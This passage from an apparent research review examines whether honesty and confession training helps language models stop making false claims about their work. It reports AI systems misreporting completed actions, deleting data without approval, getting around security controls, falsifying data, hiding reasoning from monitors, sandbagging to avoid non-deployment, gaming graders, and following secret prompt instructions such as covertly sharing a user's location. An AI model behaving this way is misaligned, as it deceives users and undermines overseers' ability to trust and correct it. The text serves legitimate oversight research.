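A second test covers misleading statements in the final response to a coding task, including false reports of completed actions, tool access, checks or continuing background work. These statements are close to the definition of a false action claim. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times Astra's and, on an updated version of the test, nearly eight times that of GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model in the new family. OpenAI chose tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its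 products, so the company doesn't expect these rates in ordinary use.

In a test closer to everyday work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had the new model write a replacement, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitor then looked for misconduct. OpenAI emphasises that Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol (34 against 73), but those flags are mostly for misconduct other than false claims, such as deleting data without approval or getting around security controls. OpenAI classes overstating success as typically low-severity, and low-severity flags fell by only 30%. These flags cover several kinds of misconduct, so the 13.62% figure for them isn't a rate of false reports, though OpenAI says that flags for deception and concealed uncertainty also fell.

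Some of this decline may reflect misconduct that the monitor missed. It judged misconduct from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. This problem affects the search test less, because that test scores what the model tells the user.

### Admission when asked

Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception in AI models, ran the only published test of Astra relevant to whether it admits wrongdoing. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. However, in response to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated false claims to a human or did not correct its earlier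 falsification.

Astra became much less likely to falsify data, but that doesn't mean it became more likely to admit it afterwards. The card gives no admission rate, and any rate would be uncertain with so few falsified runs. OpenAI has studied admission separately by training models to confess. Apollo gives the low falsification rate little weight because it had only three days for testing and Astra often wrote that it might be in a test (in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort).

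### Anthropic's models in tests and in daily use

Progress between versions hasn't been steady. On requests that needed a missing tool, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated 64.9% of the time, and its generally stronger successor, Opus 4.6, did so 74.0% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes earlier models writing out both a tool call and its result, as if a shell or a database had responded. Mythos Preview did much better, saying that it lacked the tool and suggesting an alternative.

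Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, reports that the model was markedly more honest during agentic work and failed to report flawed code far less often. The card also records individual lapses, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Claude Opus 4.8*. The model once said it was watching pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) when it wasn't, and another time it fabricated a check of which model had produced a transcript. Mowshowitz argues that these were mostly failures to do things the model could have done. If so, they resemble the unused ability in Tsui's benchmark more than a gap in knowledge.

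The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, shows the same contrast between test scores and daily use. Digital Applied takes its 4.6% figure for dishonest code summaries from this card. The comparison is with Sonnet 4.6, from a smaller line of models, so it probably exaggerates the improvement over Anthropic's best earlier models. The card also describes failures from Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an online summary, the card draws on 886 real sessions and identifies six recurring patterns. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic was cataloguing failures, so the sessions don't give a failure rate, but they show that false or unsupported reports persisted in a model with a good test score.

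Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model, released in September 2026, achieved the company's best scores to date on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic widened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a sensible addition because a model that can't finish the work has to choose between admitting it and claiming success. But the audit covers many kinds of behaviour, so a high overall score doesn't show how often the model makes false action claims. An outside evaluation by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, looked at whether the model could speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment.

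### Skill at debugging and honesty about results

Strong reasoning training evidently doesn't rule out false action claims, since GPT-5.6 Sol and o3 both had it and made many such claims in tests. None of these reports measured how well the same models corrected their own mathematics, so the contrast between the two skills rests partly on the models' general reputation. DeepSeek's distilled models come closer to a direct comparison, because they did better than ordinary models on Tsui's tests with planted errors but worse on Yin and colleagues' tests with missing tools.

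However, OpenAI's figures also show large improvements in honesty about coding work without any improvement in debugging. GPT-6 Sol misreported its coding work nearly eight times less often than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored slightly lower on an internal test of debugging research code. The smaller GPT-6 Luna misreported its work more than three times less often than its predecessor and also debugged slightly worse. These are only two pairs of models, and debugging research code isn't the same as finding one's own errors.

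Other changes in training could have reduced false reports more directly, without any transfer from mathematics. OpenAI says that it changed Astra's training at every stage, from its pretraining text to the grading during reinforcement learning. It taught the model to apply its written rules of conduct to many example situations, and it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks. Anthropic's models also changed in many ways at once. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports gains over Opus 5 in coding, mathematics and long professional tasks, as well as better audit results.

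The fall from 77.8% to 1.6% benefits the models' users, but better self-correction could explain much of it or none of it. Comparing saved versions of the models from before and after correction training could settle the question, but only the developers have those versions.

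## Training models to admit errors and testing them on other kinds of misconduct

In November and December 2025, three groups published experiments that fine-tune a model to admit errors and then test it on another kind of misconduct. All three train self-reports, meaning a model's answers when someone asks whether its earlier output or conduct was correct, honest or permitted. o3's false account of having a laptop was a self-report. The training and test tasks differ much more here than in the experiments on mathematics, but the results are considerably better.

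### From school questions to secret instructions

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote two short dialogues for each of 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. For example, when the user asks for the term for cell death caused by injury or disease, the model gives the right answer, "necrosis", in one dialogue and the wrong answer, "apoptosis", in the other. The user then asks whether the model was telling the truth, and it says yes after a right answer and no after a wrong one.

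Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, on these 770 dialogues. They trained it on both of its turns in each dialogue, so it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. The trained model gave false answers to 39% of new questions of the same kind, and it correctly reported whether an answer was true 96% of the time.

They then tested it on four tasks of 20 to 150 turns, each combining an ordinary job with a secret one. In one task, the model books flights for conference visitors but is secretly instructed to use only American Airlines, although its flights cost far more. In another, it plans a day trip and secretly shares the user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. In the other two, it poses as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address in one and to pass on a suspicious link in the other. The system prompt,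 the instructions a model receives before the conversation begins, contains the secret job and an order to keep it confidential.

After each task, a questioner asked the model to choose between two statements, one saying that it was pursuing a secret objective and the other that it was not. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times with the secret and 20 times without, and questioned the model ten times about each run. They scored the answers by precision and recall, as Yang and Jia did for retractions, and combined the two into one figure:

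F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose the model says it has a secret in 196 of the 200 interrogations where it does and in 2 of the 200 where it doesn't. Recall is then 98%, precision is 99%, and F1 is 0.98.

Before the training, GPT-4.1 never admitted a secret, so it scored 0. After training, it averaged 0.98 across the four tasks and falsely admitted a secret in at most 1% of cases. A second copy of GPT-4.1 checked the transcripts for suspicious conduct without seeing the system prompt and detected none in three of the four tasks.

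Li and colleagues also asked more open-ended questions to find out what the secret was. They divided each secret into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of the ten rounds of questioning. They recovered none of the details from the untrained model and between 28% and 100% from the trained model, depending on the task. In a harder version, the system prompt also supplied an innocent cover story, and the share recovered stayed the same in three of the four tasks.

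The model denied or refused more often when the questioning began with an open question instead of the choice between two statements. Questions about whether its responses were fully transparent also exposed the secrets fairly well, but questions about harm worked worst. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training made the model reluctant to call itself harmful, and booking expensive flights isn't obviously harmful.

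Even so, this is the strongest published evidence that training models to admit errors can transfer to situations very different from those in training. The 770 dialogues contain no tools, secrets or instructions to conceal anything.

### False answers the model can recognise

Li and colleagues then varied the training to find out what the transfer depended on. In one variation, they trained the model to admit the false answers in the dialogues but not to write them. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of the four. Part of the transfer returned when the researchers added an instruction to answer falsely, which made the false answers more like something the model would write itself.

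This resembles the failure of planted errors in Wu and colleagues' multiplication experiments, but it probably has a different cause. Before training, GPT-4.1 already reported correctly on 99% of the answers in this kind of dialogue, so training on admissions alone had almost nothing to change. Training on the false answers without the follow-up question lowered that figure to 72% (guessing would give 50%). Learning to answer falsely apparently made the model less truthful about its answers too. Li and colleagues suggest that training it to admit those answers then produced a larger change, which carried over to other settings.

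GPT-4.1's "own" errors in this experiment are also unusual, since it could answer the questions but the researchers had trained it to give false answers. Qwen's own multiplication mistakes, by contrast, were failed attempts at the correct answer.

The other main variation addresses that second kind of error. Li and colleagues took questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, and kept those that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. They treated that answer as the model's belief and built two training sets. In one, the self-reports followed the truth, so the model learned to call its usual answer false and the correct one true. In the other, they followed the belief, so it learned the reverse.

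The transfer to secret instructions mostly disappeared when the training reports matched the truth, and much but not all of it returned when they matched what the model believed. Training on the belief-based reports therefore improved honesty more, even though many of them were factually wrong and every report in the other set was correct.

The version that failed is more relevant to self-correction, because a model that has made a sincere mistake has to call its answer wrong even though it would give the same answer again. Li and colleagues trained a model to make this kind of statement, but the training did little to make it honest about its secrets. The habit that transferred seems to be one of making reports agree with what the model already represents as true. That habit doesn't help a model correct a sincere mistake, such as representing 1658 rather than 1648 as the year of the Peace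 of Westphalia.

### A secret written in the prompt

In these tests, the secret is in the system prompt, so an honest reply only has to repeat it. Li and colleagues report that the trained model disclosed its secret instructions whether or not it had carried them out. Since the models succeeded at the secret jobs in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, some of these admissions described things that had not happened. The trained model could also report secrets in transcripts written by the untrained GPT-4.1, although it recovered fewer details and the cover stories became more effective. A model that picked up a hidden goal from its training would have no text to repeat, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to that case.

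The training also made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow system instructions that conflicted with a user's request. It followed them 72% of the time before training and 61% afterwards. An order to keep a secret is itself a system instruction, so some of the model's new openness may come from this decline. Li and colleagues think the decline contributed but wasn't the main cause.

Their first variation can't settle the matter because it removed the training on false answers, and they traced the loss of obedience to that training. The experiment with Humanity's Last Exam is more convincing because both versions used the same first answers and differed only in the reports that followed. If the first answers had caused a loss of obedience, both versions should have shown it.

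The size of the improvement also partly reflects the choice of model. GPT-4.1 disclosed unusually little to begin with, so it had more room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training, disclosed up to 40% of the details. It disclosed all of them when the researchers began its reply with "My secret objective is", though a cover story cut disclosure by 40 to 48 percentage points in three of the four tasks.

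Finally, Li and colleagues found that the model admitted its secret jobs when asked, but they did not test whether it would tell the user about them unprompted. It also went on carrying out those jobs about as often as before, so the results don't show any benefit to a person who books a trip through such an agent and asks no questions.

### Five settings at Anthropic

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) covered more kinds of dishonesty, testing five situations in which versions of Anthropic's Claude often lie. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

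| Setting | What the model says | Why it says it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question | The user mentions a harmful purpose |
| Password lock | A wrong solution to a mathematics problem | Researchers trained it to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret side constraint | That it knows of no hidden instruction | Researchers trained it to follow encrypted instructions and deny them |
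| Auditing game | That it has no hidden goal | Researchers trained it to exploit flaws in how training rewards answers, and to conceal this |
| MASK | A false claim about a known fact | A role, such as campaign staffer, gives it a reason to lie |

In Wang and colleagues' training examples, the model is instructed to deceive but replies honestly. In one, it plays a car mechanic with orders to play down safety problems and has just told a driver that loud grinding from the brakes is normal. When the driver asks whether that advice was honest, the model learns to answer that it wasn't and that the fault is serious. In other examples, the user asks at the outset whether the model has deceptive instructions, and it learns to describe them. They trained the model only on the honest replies.

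Average honesty across the five settings rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the researchers also used a special prompt to put the trained model into an "honest-only" mode. To test whether any further training would make a model forget how to lie, they fine-tuned on code, ordinary instructions and web text. Honesty training had a clearly larger effect than any of these.

Honesty varied widely between settings. Training and prompt together brought it to around 80% or higher on harm pressure, the secret side constraint and MASK. In the auditing game, which is closest to what a safety team would want to do, honesty reached only 36% with honesty training, compared with 10% with prompting alone. Wang and colleagues note that half of their training data resembles MASK, so good results there are weaker evidence of transfer than good results on the encrypted instructions.

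The password lock is the most relevant case for mathematics. Honesty training contained no mathematics, yet training and prompt together recovered 58% of the performance that the password would have unlocked. The model could already solve these problems and had learned to underperform, so the recovery is not clear evidence of transfer from honesty to problem-solving. Adding random noise to the model's internal state also worked very well in this setting, which suggests that the learned underperformance was easy to disrupt.

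It is also unclear to what extent the false solutions were lies. When the model continued the conversation in the user's voice, it reported an error in 77% of the wrong solutions, but also in 40% of the right ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results on detecting lies hard to interpret across the field. Three of Wang and colleagues' five settings use models trained to lie, though the researchers looked for evidence of belief in each.

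Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise their own falsehoods, separately from whether they would admit them. They gave each model transcripts of its own statements and asked which contained falsehoods. Before honesty training, the average AUROC was 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, so models that answered honestly only 27% of the time could already identify most of their false statements. The best combination of training and prompting raised the average AUROC to 0.88.

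The models did better at this when the prompt quoted the transcript than when a user asked in a follow-up whether the last reply was a lie. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that in arithmetic, models flagged a false claim much more often when it was labeled as something other than their own reasoning.

### Confessions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write a confession, a second output that comes after its answer. When a system message asks for the confession, the model lists everything the answer should have achieved, judges whether it did, and notes any doubts or difficult decisions. A separate model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and then admits it keeps the reward for cheating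 and earns another for the admission.

In principle, a model could also fool the grader that scores its confession. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honest confessions to earn more reward. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then earns the most reward for the answer. Lying again in the confession would also work half the time. But the model can easily show how it tricked the tests, and the grader can easily check this, so an honest confession should convince the grader more than half the time.

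One test of this used a grader that was bad at counting. One task asked for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its length, and the grader often accepted the labels. In its confession, the model counted the words again and reported that it had not followed the instruction. During training, the model's answers fooled the grader more often. The rate at which it admitted failures also rose, to nearly 100%, even though the same weak grader scored the confessions.

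OpenAI then tested the trained model on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke scheming, cheating, disobedience and hallucination. On average, the probability that the model broke the rules and failed to confess was 4.4%. This figure depends on both how often the model broke the rules and how often it then failed to confess. It would mean that the model concealed or missed about 9% of its violations if it broke the rules in half of its responses, but 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

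OpenAI reports that nearly all the failures occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model "simply didn't realize it had made a mistake". Training a model to confess evidently doesn't help with errors it hasn't noticed.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference, because the model already rarely confessed to things it hadn't done. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often stated that it had failed an objective and less often wrote that it was unsure. The exception was a test for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), where training seemed to make confessions worse. The test warns the model that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. In most of the cases, the trained model admitted to giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the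 limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, though the motive is surely what an overseer would most want to know.

### Whether there was any dishonesty to correct

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the study with Wang, argues that training in honest self-report transfers only if the model would otherwise have been dishonest on the training examples. Training a model to say that elephants are larger than mice, for example, can't make it more honest, because it already says so. Marks cites Li and colleagues' experiment with admissions alone, in which GPT-4.1 was already honest about false answers that somebody else had supplied, and training on them had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues instructed the model to deceive in their examples, so the training had dishonesty to correct, and it transferred.

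By the same argument, OpenAI's training should have done little for honesty. Nothing in its tasks gave the model an obvious reason to lie in a confession, and GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training. Marks thinks the training probably made the model more thorough rather than more honest.

Marks had first suspected that the model was just learning what the grader rewarded. Gabriel Wu, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the tests used different grading instructions, specific to the misconduct in each test, and Marks withdrew the suggestion. Wu also conceded that the training grader seemed to score long confessions higher, and a long confession contains more sentences that might sound like an admission. If length improved the test results, false admissions should also have risen, and on some tests they rose slightly.

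OpenAI's researchers then examined the untrained model's failed confessions and found no deliberate omissions. This supports Marks, since training can't make a model stop lying if it wasn't lying before. Boaz Barak, another OpenAI researcher, agreed that the tests were not designed to provoke dishonest confessions. But he maintained that the trained confessions were better and more precise, and that the method could be scaled up because it works on ordinary training tasks.

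Wu's best counterexample was the word-count experiment. The model learned to mislead the grader because that earned reward, without anyone setting out to make it dishonest, and its confessions still improved. Many real training tasks have flaws that a model can exploit like this, so Marks's condition may hold more often than his argument implies. Marks replied that the confessions might have improved without any confession training. In his unpublished experiments, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks had not become less willing to admit it. Barak expected that without confession training, confessions would have stayed at the same level. Repeating the experiment without the confession reward would show who is right, but OpenAI had not done so and did not promise to.

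Wu also suggested that a model that tries harder to work out whether it did something wrong is, for most purposes, close to being more honest. That is probably true for someone relying on the confession, but the difference matters for self-correction. Confession training could in principle help a model correct itself elsewhere if it teaches the model to recheck its work more carefully, which is a form of error detection, but not if it only makes the model more candid.

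Candour is also limited when the grader can't tell what went wrong. A commenter on Barak and colleagues' article argues that when people struggle to spot a fault, a model may learn to report what a human reviewer would have said about the answer. Such a confession is as hard to check as the answer itself. Barak and colleagues accept a milder version of this concern, that a model might confess honestly when asked but not reveal what people didn't know to ask about.

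### Tests on models that already conceal facts

The experiments by Li and by Wang mostly gave models a reason to lie or trained them to lie. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for models that already lied. Open models from Chinese developers often refuse to answer or give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong, but they sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have the information. The researchers wrote 90 test questions, with more than 1,500 facts that a truthful answer might mention, and fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on examples like those Wang and colleagues used.

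None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, but Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model, disclosed 73% of the facts over ten answers per question, up from 26%. The training could not have taught the model these facts, so it must have learned them earlier. Fine-tuning on a standard collection of ordinary chat responses also made answers more truthful, but by less. Some of the gain may therefore come from further training weakening the censorship, and the rest from greater honesty.

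Here too, disclosure improved much more than detection. After honesty training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking became slightly better at identifying its own false answers, and Qwen3-32B did not improve. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that training on confessions may make models confess more overall, which narrows the difference in confession rates between true and false answers. Even before honesty training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones when a user asked whether its last response contained inaccuracies.

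Transfer of self-report also seems to depend on the details of the hidden behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested an earlier method on models with seven hidden behaviours. Success ranged from almost perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model had acquired it. The paper's own method trains a separate add-on for each model, using the data that produced the behaviour. This made the reports more dependable and roughly halved the rate of false ones. But it also makes training more similar to the test, so the results are less informative about general transfer.

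*Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps admission entirely separate from ordinary answering. The honest persona exists only in a set of added weights, which stays switched off while the model does its normal work. Training the persona therefore can't make the model less obedient, as training did in Li and colleagues' experiment. It also can't make the model more likely to correct an error in an ordinary reply.

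### Willingness to disclose and skill at finding errors

A model discloses a fault only if it recognises the fault and then reports it:

share of faults disclosed = share recognised × share reported once recognised

In Li and colleagues' tests, the first factor was presumably close to 1 from the start, because the secret was written in the prompt. Training raised the second factor from 0 to nearly 1. Recognition showed no sign of improving on the factual questions, where the share of correct reports was 99% before training and 96% after.

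The same training would do much less for sincere mistakes. Suppose a model recognises 10% of its own errors in algebra when someone asks about them, roughly the best rate at which Tsui's models recovered from their own mistakes. If it currently reports half of the errors it recognises, it discloses 5% of all its errors. Making it perfectly candid would raise this only to 10%. To disclose more, the model would have to find more of its errors, which is what self-correction training in mathematics tries to teach.

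So the transfer from factual questions to secret instructions doesn't show that mathematical self-correction would transfer as well. Marks's argument gives a reason to doubt that mathematics training would make a model more candid. In SCoRe, for example, the model earns reward for replacing a wrong answer with a right one. It therefore has no incentive to hide an error it has found, and the training has little dishonesty to correct. This is an inference that nobody has tested directly.

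False action claims involve both factors, in proportions that vary with the situation. Sethi and colleagues attribute most fabrication to failures that the model had to infer. Training in candour would do little for those, because an agent that doesn't notice missing data could honestly report that it found nothing wrong. Candour should help more with Zhu and colleagues' forced-choice tasks, where the failure was obvious. It should also help with a case Casademunt and colleagues mention, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results that it knew the user could not check.

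An experiment could measure the two abilities separately by giving both tests to models trained in only one. Researchers would train one copy of a model to correct itself in mathematics and another on Li and colleagues' dialogues. They would ask both copies about secret instructions and show each its own answers in a new subject, including uncorrected errors, without saying which were wrong. If, compared with the untrained model, the mathematics copy disclosed more secrets or the dialogue copy found more errors, training in one ability would have transferred to the other.

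The closest existing result comes from Li and colleagues, who tested their trained model on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam. Once they told it to reason step by step, it scored about the same as the original GPT-4.1. Training the model to admit errors had not made it noticeably better at avoiding or correcting them, although a small change in how often it corrected itself would not show in the final scores.
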